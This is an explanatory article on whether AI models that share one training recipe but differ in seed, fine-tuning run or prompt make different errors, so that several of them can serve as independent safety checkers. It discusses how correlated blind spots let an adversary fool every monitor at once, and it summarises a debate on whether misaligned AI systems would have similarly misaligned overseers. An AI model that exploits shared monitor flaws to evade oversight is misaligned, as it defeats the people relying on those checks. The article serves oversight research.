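# Random seeds, fine-tuning runs and prompts as cheap sources of diversity among AI models

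## Models from one recipe and the case for making them differ

Training an AI model involves random choices, so a developer who runs the same training process twice gets two different models. The fixed parts of the process make up its recipe: an architecture (the layout of the neural network), a body of training data, an objective that scores the network's output, and settings such as the size of each learning step. A random number generator determines the rest, most importantly the network's starting weights (the adjustable numbers that training tunes) and the order of the training data. Same-recipe models differ only in the random parts.

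Researchers mostly treat this variation as noise that gets in the way of comparing methods, but it could also be useful. AI models now often check each other's work by reading an agent's planned actions, or a user's request, and flagging the dangerous ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses the term AI oversight for models that grade or help to train other models. A single checker misses some dangerous inputs, and a second helps only if it catches some of those. Training several unrelated models, each with its own data and design, costs more than most budgets allow. The practical question is whether much cheaper changes, such as a new random seed, another round of fine-tuning or just a different prompt, can produce models that catch what the others miss.

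### Where chance enters a model's training

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of material, such as sample answers or human preferences between answers, until the model follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. (The whole series of fine-tuning stages is usually called post-training.) Developers can make many fine-tuned models from one base model. A prompt is text that the finished model reads along with its input, and it doesn't change the model's weights. An operator can prompt a model to check whether an action could destroy data, then run the same model again with a prompt to check whether the user ever requested the action.

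An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one decision. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) define a pretraining ensemble as K models trained with the same data, size and settings but different seeds, whose scores for each possible next piece of text are averaged. A fine-tuning ensemble starts from one base model and varies the seed only during fine-tuning. When the models are checkers, the operator is more likely to combine their verdicts than their scores, either by a vote or by letting any one member raise the alarm.

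The random seed is the number from which the generator starts. With a fixed seed, the generator produces the same sequence every time, which makes the training run reproducible if the rest of the computing environment is also the same, according to *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022). In pretraining, the seed sets the starting weights, the order of the data and, in recipes that use it, dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step to prevent overfitting. The seed sets less in fine-tuning, because the starting weights come from the base model. In the fine-tuning runs of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), it set only the order of the examples. Some developers train a small add-on, called an adapter, instead of the whole network. The seed then also sets the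 adapter's starting weights, as in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026).

Graphics processors (GPUs) add a source of variation that no seed controls. To save time, they do not always carry out arithmetic in the same order, and rounding then makes the results differ very slightly. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of 0.003% in a single operation. They then trained 100 small image classifiers for each source of randomness, holding the other sources fixed. Two classifiers that differed only in their starting weights disagreed on 10.7% of images, and two that differed only in GPU arithmetic disagreed on 10.5%. Even changing one weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent produced nearly as much variation as all the sources together. Training amplifies any disturbance, so its source hardly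 matters. In the experiments in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), disagreement between runs fell to zero only on an ordinary processor, with every other source of randomness removed.

Later work on language models supports the same conclusion. Kim and colleagues found that varying either the starting weights or the data order gives most of the benefit of an ensemble. Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with the same seed and compared which jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training) worked on the resulting models. The repeats were barely more alike than runs with different seeds. Changing the seed therefore probably adds little diversity beyond what repeating the run would give.

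How much this matters depends on the inputs. Developers usually compare models on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. Inputs that differ systematically from the training data are called out of distribution. For example, a long script in an obscure programming language is out of distribution for a checker trained on office tasks in English. Two models can score the same on held-out data but behave differently out of distribution, because the training data didn't determine how to handle those inputs. A recipe that allows this is called underspecified. Much of a safety checker's important work is on out-of-distribution inputs, since the attack that most needs catching may not resemble anything in the training set.

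### What each option costs

A new prompt is the option that takes by far the least work and compute. It needs no training, so someone only has to write it and run the model again.

A new fine-tuning run comes next, and its price varies greatly with the method. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) spent about $1,700 in total to fine-tune a model for research tasks, while an earlier system of the same kind cost more than $30,000 to train. Even the lower figure is not cheap, and according to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

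A new pretraining run costs the most. The language model in *EngGPT2* (2026) took roughly 235,000 GPU-hours to pretrain and about 4,000 to post-train, or €470,000 and €8,000 at that project's assumed rate of €2 an hour. The ratio is less extreme in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly released family of models. Its 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days to pretrain and nine to post-train on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, for some $2.75 million in all. Those nine days include repeated runs of each stage to find good settings, which a developer who only wants a second copy could skip. But the Olmo developers later continued their best reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, so heavy post-training can reduce the saving. More people can afford to pretrain smaller models, though far from everyone can. Chang and colleagues cite a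 set of ten pretraining runs of a 7-billion-parameter model that took about 15,000 GPU-hours each.

Kim and colleagues point out that the computation needed to run an ensemble is the sum over its members. Three checkers of equal size therefore take about three times as much computation to run as one, however they were made.

The more expensive ways of producing different models generally leave them with less in common. One model under two prompts has a single set of weights, two fine-tuning runs share everything the base model learned, and separate pretraining runs share only the recipe. The difference in cost alone does not establish that behaviour diverges in the same order, though that would be a natural expectation.

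### What a common flaw does to three checkers

Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of bad inputs, and an alarm sounds if any of them flags an input. The joint miss rate is the share of bad inputs that all three miss. If the misses are independent, so that one checker missing an input doesn't change the chance that the others miss it, the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is a hundredth of a single checker's miss rate.

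Suppose instead that 5% of bad inputs get past all three checkers because of a common flaw, and that the remaining misses are independent. Each checker still misses 10% overall, so testing them one at a time would give the same miss rates as before. Each one misses 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%, of the other bad inputs. The joint miss rate is therefore 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 5.0%. This is fifty times the earlier figure, and adding checkers with the same flaw cannot bring it below 5%.

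| Arrangement | Bad inputs missed if misses are independent | Bad inputs missed if 5% fool every checker |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 10% |
| Three checkers, any flag raises the alarm | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Three checkers, two flags needed | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Ten checkers, any flag raises the alarm | under 0.0001% | 5.0% |

A shared flaw of this kind can easily come from the recipe. If the people who labelled the training data tended to approve of confident explanations, every run on those labels is likely to learn to accept them without checking. This is a structural flaw, meaning one that the data or the objective itself rewards, and changing the seed does not change the labels.

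The 5% in the example is invented, but the dependence it implies, a correlation of 0.47 between the misses of any two checkers, is plausible. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. The three models were right 91 to 93% of the time, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. These models come from three different companies, so even unrelated models are not fully independent, which matters when judging how far seeds, fine-tuning runs and prompts fall short as substitutes for them. Goel and colleagues had already found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

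Hossain and colleagues also convert correlation into an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. They made ten judges from five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) by giving each model two prompts. With ρ at about 0.21, the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The effective number measures how much noise is removed by averaging the judges' votes. It does not determine the joint miss rate, because pairs of judges can often fail together even if all of them rarely do.

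All these percentages assume that bad inputs arrive more or less by chance. An adversary who can find the flaw the models share will send only inputs that exploit it, so the joint miss rate for those inputs is 100%, even though 95% of bad inputs fall outside the flaw.

### Hubinger and Shah on whether AI systems will be alike

The flaws that matter most may be common to all the models. In 2020 two AI alignment researchers, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, disagreed in an online exchange about how likely advanced AI systems in general are to share flaws in alignment, meaning whether a system pursues what people want of it.

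Hubinger expected the systems to be very similar. He reasoned that training the first advanced system would cost far more than running it, so its owners would deploy many copies and fine-tune them for particular jobs instead of training new ones. Most other organisations would buy access. Those that built their own would copy the method that had already worked, because a failed training run would be so expensive. He concluded that the systems in use at any time would probably all be aligned to about the same degree, or all be misaligned. If so, a misaligned system would probably have a misaligned overseer.

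Shah replied that people should nearly always specify in what way the systems are alike. He argued that Hubinger's economic reasons supported similarity in algorithms but not in fine-tuning data. He expected alignment to depend significantly on how a model is fine-tuned, and fine-tuning to vary from task to task, as it already did for OpenAI's GPT-3. Shah still expected systems to end up similarly aligned, but because people would put in the effort to make them so, rather than for Hubinger's reasons.

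Hubinger agreed that fine-tuning matters to some extent. But he argued that once a system is general enough to do everything its users need, a prompt or a little fine-tuning only tells it which task to do, and he did not expect this to change whether the system is really trying to do what they ask. If the system already had a wrong goal, he thought fine-tuning would mostly preserve it. He also expected models trained by the same basic process to end up with similar wrong goals, because the process favours some goals, such as simpler ones, over others. Shah asked whether this was supposed to hold for GPT-3 or only for mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to reach some internal goal. Hubinger said he had in mind roughly a fairly coherent mesa-optimizer, and that he felt pretty uncertain.

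The main question is which part of training determines a model's alignment. If Hubinger is right, a new prompt or seed may change how a checker works but leave its worst flaw unchanged. Shah's view leaves more room for variety, but the variety he described came from different fine-tuning data, and a new seed on the same data is a much smaller change.

### The four premises

The argument for using seeds, fine-tuning runs and prompts to make models differ depends on all of the following premises if someone is trying to get past the checkers. It doesn't need the third if the only concern is accidents.

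1. Same-recipe models behave differently out of distribution. Without this, a second model is only a more expensive way of running the first.
2. They differ on the flaws that matter. Two checkers might disagree on hundreds of borderline inputs and still share the one blind spot that lets a disaster through. What helps is a difference in the learned rule, the regularity a model has come to rely on. A checker that goes by alarming words and a checker that goes by what the action would do will fail on different inputs.
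3. The differences survive an adversary's search. An attacker who can try many inputs will look for one that fools every checker at once, and such an input may exist even when the checkers seldom fail together by chance.
4. The way the operator combines the verdicts turns a difference into a catch. If one checker out of three sees the problem, the alarm has to sound.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but a majority vote among the fifteen was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer, which let them outvote the models that got it right.

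Letting any single checker raise the alarm avoids this problem but causes more false alarms. If each of three checkers wrongly flags 2% of harmless inputs, independently of the others, the group wrongly flags 5.9%. Requiring two flags cuts that to about 0.1%, but a harmful input that only one checker flags then gets through.

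## Underspecification: what training leaves undecided

Much of the evidence for the first premise, that models trained with the same recipe behave differently out of distribution, goes back to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, mostly at Google, retrained models for images, text and medical records, changing only small details such as the seed. They also defined the problem.

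Training searches a class of possible predictors, F, for one with low risk, meaning a low average loss on data like the training data:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here f is a predictor (a trained model that maps inputs to answers), X is an input, Y is the correct answer, ℓ is the loss, which grows as f(X) gets further from Y, and P is the distribution that the training data come from. F* is the set of predictors whose risk, R_P(f), is close to the lowest available. A recipe is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. A held-out score only estimates R_P(f), so it can't be used to tell those members apart.

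A recipe can be underspecified even when the model has exactly the right form. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in the outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day, but the share of the population infected at the peak is about 30% in the first case and under 5% in the second. In the simulation, the forecast depended on the starting value of D used in the fitting.

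D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural flaws. A skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors draw around suspicious spots is an example of a structural flaw. The ink reflects a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information missing from the photograph, so a model that ignores the ink gets a worse held-out score. F* therefore contains no predictor that ignores the ink, and every run should learn to use it. When a recipe is underspecified, F* may well contain a good predictor, but the training data don't distinguish it from the others in F*. Rerunning the recipe is a rough test of which problem is present, because a structural flaw should hurt every run about equally, while underspecification should make the runs differ.

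Two related terms are common in this literature. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) describes a Rashomon set as a set of models with similar accuracy on one task, and predictive multiplicity as their disagreement on individual cases. F* is therefore a kind of Rashomon set. Research on multiplicity often concerns ordinary test data, such as patients from the same hospital, whereas D'Amour and colleagues were mainly interested in inputs from elsewhere. Usage is loose, though. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) treats the Rashomon effect and underspecification as two names for the existence of many equally good models, and predictive multiplicity as a problem that arises from it.

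### A classifier with two features

A very small example shows how a seed can decide an answer, and also how every seed can lead to the same wrong one. A linear classifier multiplies each of two features by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total is positive:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Gradient descent adjusts the classifier's weights, one example at a time, in the direction that most reduces the loss. For a linear classifier, that direction is always a multiple of the input, so training can move the weights only along directions that occur in the training data.

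Suppose the two features are always equal in training. The inputs are (1, 1), where the correct answer is yes, and (−1, −1), where it is no. Every update adds the same amount to both weights, so w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value. One run might start at (0.3, −0.1) and finish at (5.3, 4.9), while another starts at (−0.2, 0.1) and finishes at (4.8, 5.1). Both runs are right on all held-out data. On the input (1, −1), however, the score is w₁ − w₂, which depends only on the seed. It is 0.4 in the first run and −0.3 in the second, so the two runs give opposite answers. If each weight is equally likely to start out larger, half of all runs are right on this input, whichever answer is correct.

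This case favors an operator with several checkers. Three runs all fail on (1, −1) with probability 1/8, and ten runs all fail with probability of about 1 in 1,000. But each run's answer is randomly determined only once, during training. A run classifies (2, −2) and (0.5, −0.5) the same way as (1, −1), so three runs that all fail on (1, −1) would keep missing inputs of this type, however many arrived.

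Now suppose the second feature is always three times the first in the training data. The inputs are (1, 3) for yes and (−1, −3) for no, and the weights start very close to zero. Every update moves the weights along (1, 3), so every run ends near a multiple of (1, 3), such as (0.5, 1.5). With those weights, the second feature supplies 4.5 of the total score of 5 on the input (1, 3). Suppose also that outside the training data the correct answer follows the first feature. For the input (1, −3) the answer should be yes, but the score is 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, and every run wrongly answers no.

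The training data did not require this. The weights (5, 0), which ignore the second feature, also give (1, 3) a score of 5, so they have the same training loss, and they classify (1, −3) correctly. F* contains this good classifier, but gradient descent from tiny starting weights never reaches it. The seed still decides a few answers. On (3, −1), the two features contribute 1.5 and −1.5, which cancel, so the score depends only on what remains of the starting weights. The recipe is therefore underspecified, yet all its runs fail on (1, −3), the input that matters.

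Someone who compared runs only on (1, −3) might mistake this for a structural flaw. A new seed helps with neither problem, but rescaling helps with this one. Dividing the second feature by three before training would recreate the example with equal features, and half the runs would then be right. The flaw would be structural if the first feature sometimes contradicted the training labels and the second never did. Relying on the second feature would then give a lower training loss than relying on the first, even after rescaling.

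### The preference for easy features

Neural networks can show a strong preference of the same kind. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Harshay Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on images that joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. After training, they shuffled one half at a time among the images. Shuffling the photographs left accuracy essentially unchanged, but shuffling the digits reduced it to chance.

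They also made synthetic data in which they could measure a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs. The networks used only the simplest feature, even when it was less reliable than the others. As the three-to-one example would suggest, combining several networks into an ensemble did not fix the problem.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues later established simplicity bias rigorously for networks with a single hidden layer, in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023). The bias is less extreme when the simple features are informative only for certain subgroups. In the experiments in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023), networks trained on such data did not entirely ignore the complex features.

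A newer theory treats learning as data compression. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that a network settles on the predictor p with the lowest total cost:

cost = L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the predictor, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that the predictor needs compared with the best possible predictor. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.1 extra bits per example, while a sound rule takes 1,100 bits to describe and needs no extra bits. The shortcut needs fewer bits in total up to 10,000 examples, and the sound rule needs fewer beyond that. Marty and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with a misleading colour and a watermark added, and the networks moved from one feature to another as the theory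 predicts.

If both rules predict the training data equally well, D(p) is the same for both, and more data of the same kind won't favor the sound rule. More data can even do harm, because with enough of it, learning an intricate cue that works only in the training environments becomes worthwhile. The theory also suggests that for most amounts of data, training should clearly favor one solution, so runs with different seeds should agree. Runs should be most likely to differ when training favors two solutions about equally.

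### Stress tests on retrained models

In each of their deep-learning case studies, D'Amour and colleagues retrained a model several times with a different seed or some other small change and confirmed that the held-out scores were nearly equal. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour.

They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet's labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, from a single pretrained model. The stress tests used distorted ImageNet photographs and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives mean accuracies, with standard deviations between runs in brackets. The last row is calculated from their figures.

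| Measure | 50 ResNet-50 runs | 30 BiT runs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Accuracy, pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Accuracy, altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Accuracy, ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |
| Disagreement between two runs, ImageNet | 16% | 6% |
| Disagreement between two runs, ObjectNet | 51% | 25% |
| Ceiling on how often a second run corrects an error, ObjectNet | 34% | 26% |

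The ResNet runs varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and their ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which runs would do well. On ObjectNet, their accuracies varied only slightly, but more than randomly scattered errors would explain.

Two classifiers that choose among many classes can disagree when both are wrong, so the disagreement figures from D'Amour and colleagues don't measure how often one run is right where another is wrong. They do set an upper limit on it. Averaged over all pairs of runs, the cases in which only the first run is right are as common as those in which only the second is. A second run can therefore correct the first on at most 25.5% of ObjectNet images, half of the 51% on which ResNet-50 runs disagree. Since the average ResNet-50 run got 74.1% of the images wrong, a second run corrects at most 25.5 / 74.1, or about 34%, of the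 first run's errors, and at least 65% remain. The limit is lower for BiT, perhaps because its runs share a pretrained model, though BiT also differs from ResNet-50 in size and training data.

Averaging doesn't necessarily rescue the better runs either. On pixelated images, the average of all 50 ResNets' predictions never matched the best single run.

D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The models' ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. Two runs with nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) on the four familiar cameras differed markedly on the new one. A similar test of ten skin-condition classifiers was less conclusive. Accuracy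 varied between runs within several skin types, but sampling noise could plausibly explain the variation in all but one.

For the language experiments, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an older language model with 340 million parameters in the version tested, with five seeds and fine-tuned each result 20 times, which gave 100 models per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. In the stress test, the models compared sentences about people in various occupations, such as a doctor or a mechanic, with the same sentences about a man or a woman. The researchers then measured how closely each model's associations between gender and occupation followed the share of women in each occupation in US statistics. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although the models' ordinary scores ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. On a second task, deciding whom a pronoun refers to, the correlation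 ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Other BERT runs varied in how much they relied on word overlap instead of sentence structure.

Every run showed the gender association, so at least part of it probably came from the data. The seed changed how strong it was. Models fine-tuned from the same base model tended to resemble each other, which shows that the pretraining seed mattered. But the variance ratios that D'Amour and colleagues report imply that some 70 to 75% of the variance in the gender correlations arose between fine-tuning runs on the same base model. That share is imprecise because there were only five pretraining seeds, but fine-tuning, which takes less compute than pretraining, seems to have produced most of the variation here.

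A study of hospital records bears most directly on whether different training runs make different mistakes. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models, from five seeds and three types of network, to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance became worse and more varied. Two models that differed only in seed each changed many decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times. However, the study counted changed decisions rather than wrong ones, so it doesn't establish that either model would have been right where the other was wrong.

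They also show theoretically that, in a shallow network whose first layer is random and untrained, an adversary who knows that layer can find a small shift of the inputs that roughly triples the network's error. The same shift barely affects a network with a different random layer. This result is very favourable to seed diversity, but the two layers have nothing in common because neither was trained. Networks that train all their layers on the same data have more chance to develop the same weakness.

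### Newer evidence, much of it from medicine

Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (October 2026) in effect updated the eye-disease test in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*. They trained a grading model with four seeds and measured its agreement with the reference grades on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.882 on the original dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.009, and 0.410 on an outside dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.057. The standard deviation was about six times larger on the outside dataset, but still small compared with the 0.47 drop in agreement that the runs shared. The best run detected 35% of the outside images that showed disease serious enough for referral, and the worst detected 16%. That difference would matter to a developer, but none of the four models was fit for screening.

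Studies of image segmentation, in which a model outlines a tumour or other growth, mostly also find that results vary more between seeds on unfamiliar data. They commonly score the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's from 0 to 1. In *Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation*, the standard deviation over five seeds was 0.005 to 0.006 on familiar datasets and 0.014 to 0.020 on unfamiliar ones. *AdaSwitch3D* reports a standard deviation of 0.044 to 0.057 on breast scans from hospitals outside the training data, which is larger than most of the differences between the methods it compares. The effect also depends on what the model is outlining. On brain scans from Africa, *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* reports that seeds mattered as much as the choice between two systems for the core of a tumour, but far less for the whole tumour.

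Some of these figures are probably too high because the datasets were small. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, 2025) gathered standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.024 between runs from earlier medical-imaging studies. They calculated that a typical value of 0.01 is enough to make a one-point advantage of one method over another untrustworthy, however large the test set. Their estimates come from datasets of a few hundred cases, and they expect less overall variation on larger ones.

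Performance can also drop on out-of-distribution data without varying much between seeds. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about liver scans. Over three seeds, its accuracy averaged 66.5% on internal data and 52.2% on external data, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.47 points. The three runs may still have failed on different scans despite their similar accuracy. In *MVC-Bench* (2026), the seed's effect on a medical model's calibration depended strongly on the base model. Some base models gave nearly the same calibration with every seed, so an operator cannot assume that new seeds will produce much variety.

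Lockfisch and colleagues come closer to measuring shared errors. They trained 1,500 medical-image classifiers in groups of 50 that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. The runs in a group disagreed on anywhere from 1.2% of test images, for one type of network on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasound. All 50 runs misclassified other images. They then formed ensembles that answered only when every member agreed and otherwise referred the case to a doctor. These ensembles were more accurate on the cases they answered, but they still gave wrong answers when all their members made the same error, most noticeably on chest X-rays. All the test images came from the same sources as the training data, so the experiment does not show whether shared errors become more or less common out of distribution.

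Resistance to deliberate tampering with inputs varies much more between seeds than accuracy does. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines how often one can prove that no small alteration to an input would change a model's answer. This rate had a standard deviation of 28.8 points over ten seeds, and the best and worst seeds were 83 points apart. An earlier study of ImageNet accuracy found a standard deviation of 0.1 points over 50 seeds. These robustness scores don't show whether two models are vulnerable on the same inputs, so an attacker could still find alterations that fool both.

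Many of the answers that change with the seed are close calls. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained each of their patient-risk models 100 times. For simulated patients with a true risk of 40 to 50%, the middle 95% of estimates from their larger neural network spanned about 14 percentage points when only the seed changed. The span was 49 points when each run instead trained on a fresh sample of 500 patients, so new data produced far more variety than new seeds. The yes-or-no decisions changed mainly for patients close to the treatment threshold, where a small shift in the estimate can reverse the decision even if both models weigh the patient's symptoms in nearly the same way.

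## Telling random noise from a different learned rule

Two models trained with the same recipe can get different scores for several reasons. One is sampling noise, where two equally accurate models score differently because the test happens to contain more of the inputs that one of them gets wrong. The models may also disagree on scattered borderline inputs, like the patients near the treatment threshold in Miller and Blume's study. Or they may have learned different rules, and so give different answers to a whole class of inputs.

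The distinction matters when choosing checkers. Suppose checkers trained with the same recipe miss, on average, half of all scripts that delete data. If the misses are scattered, each run misses a different random half. If the runs learned different rules, half of them might miss every such script and the other half none. Either way, three runs picked at random will all miss a given script 12.5% of the time on average. But if the rules differ, a few test scripts are enough to identify the good runs, and an operator who keeps one of them will catch every script that deletes data. If the misses are scattered, no run is better than another, and nobody can predict which scripts will get past all three.

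### How much of the variation is luck

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images in half and found that the top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so a high score was almost no evidence of a better model.

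To estimate the real differences, let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify test image i. If a run's error on one image has no bearing on its errors on other images, each image works like a separate coin flip with its own bias. The variance of the runs' error rates on n images is then (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). Anything above that level points to real differences in accuracy, which would persist on an endless supply of similar images. Jordan proved that this estimate is right on average:

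true variance ≈ n/(n − 1) × [observed variance − (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)]

For the CIFAR-10 classifiers, the coin-flip model predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The observed figure was 0.149, which leaves very little variation for real differences between the classifiers to explain.

| Models | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, full training | 0.15 points | 0.03 points |
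| CIFAR-10 classifier, training cut short | 0.56 points | 0.52 points |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

The BERT figures come from fine-tuning each model size 1,000 times to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. Luck accounts for about 93% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) between BERT-base runs but only about 14% between BERT-large runs.

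The BERT-large runs really did differ in quality, but that doesn't mean they learned different rules. Jordan treats them as a case of unstable training, in which test accuracy can vary by more than 15 points. A run that goes wrong produces a worse model, which doesn't necessarily catch anything the good runs miss.

Models can also learn different rules even when the true variance is close to zero, because two rules can be equally accurate overall if each fails on a class of inputs that the other handles. Comparing pairs of images can help detect this, since a model whose rule fails on a class of images should tend to get those images wrong together. Jordan found only five pairs in the CIFAR-10 test set whose errors departed from independence by more than 2%, so these classifiers show hardly any sign of different rules on familiar images.

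Accuracy varied more between classifiers on unfamiliar images, however. Across 1,000 ImageNet classifiers, the true standard deviation was 0.034 points on the standard test images and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which uses drawings instead of photographs. This fits the ImageNet stress tests by D'Amour and colleagues, though Jordan could not explain it.

Language models' scores can vary more than chance can explain, even on an ordinary benchmark. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the sampling error on a 1,000-item test. When every run answers the same questions, independent errors cannot produce more variation than the sampling error, so much of this variation probably came from real differences between the runs.

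### Runs that learned different rules

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test.

McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the runs relied on the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made up entirely of its words. For example, "the nurse thanked the pilot" contains every word of "the pilot thanked the nurse" but doesn't imply it. The table shows accuracy on five kinds of sentence pair where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

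| Kind of sentence pair | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

A run could improve on these pairs by answering "no" more readily, but it would then lose about as much on pairs where the words overlap and the answer is yes. Every run scored at least 93% on those pairs, so the better runs must have been using sentence structure to some extent. None used it reliably, since the best run scored only 66.2% on swapped sentences, where guessing scores 50%. The runs differ in how much they rely on a shortcut, which is less clear-cut than a choice between two rules.

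Changing the seed had practically no effect on how the models read passive sentences, although it had a large effect on a closely related kind of sentence. All 100 runs misread nearly every passive, for example taking "the student was stopped by the doctor" to mean that the student stopped the doctor. An ensemble of all 100 would make the same mistake, so seeds can't always be relied on for diversity.

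Agents trained by trial and reward can differ more sharply. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simple maze and tested them in over 10 million episodes. In one experiment, 100 agents that differed only in their random seed learned to reach a yellow line. The researchers then replaced the line with two new objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. When the objects were a red line and a yellow gem, most agents went to the gem, which suggests that they followed colour rather than shape. When the objects were a green line and a yellow gem, many agents went to the line and others to the gem. Most agents in this second test still found their way efficiently.

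The cause seems to be how the agents receive images. On a screen, yellow is a mixture of red and green, and each agent gets the red, green and blue parts of the picture as separate grids of numbers. It can learn to find the yellow line in either the red grid or the green one, and training rewards both equally. Agents that rely on the green grid then tend to go to a green line, while those that rely on the red grid tend to go to the gem. This explanation is only partial, since on black backgrounds an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variance in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line.

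These agents differ in the way an operator wants, since knowing which grid an agent uses helps predict what it will do with new objects. But they differed mostly in which colour signal they followed. Most of them failed the red-line test if the goal was to seek lines of any colour, and a new seed seldom helped.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line and searched their behaviour for oddities. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Each test used 1,000 mazes, so luck in the testing can't explain that agent's preference. The rate of roughly 1 in 500 is much less certain, because one case in 512 is compatible with true rates from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000. The search also covered many oddities, so some agent was likely to stand out in one of them.

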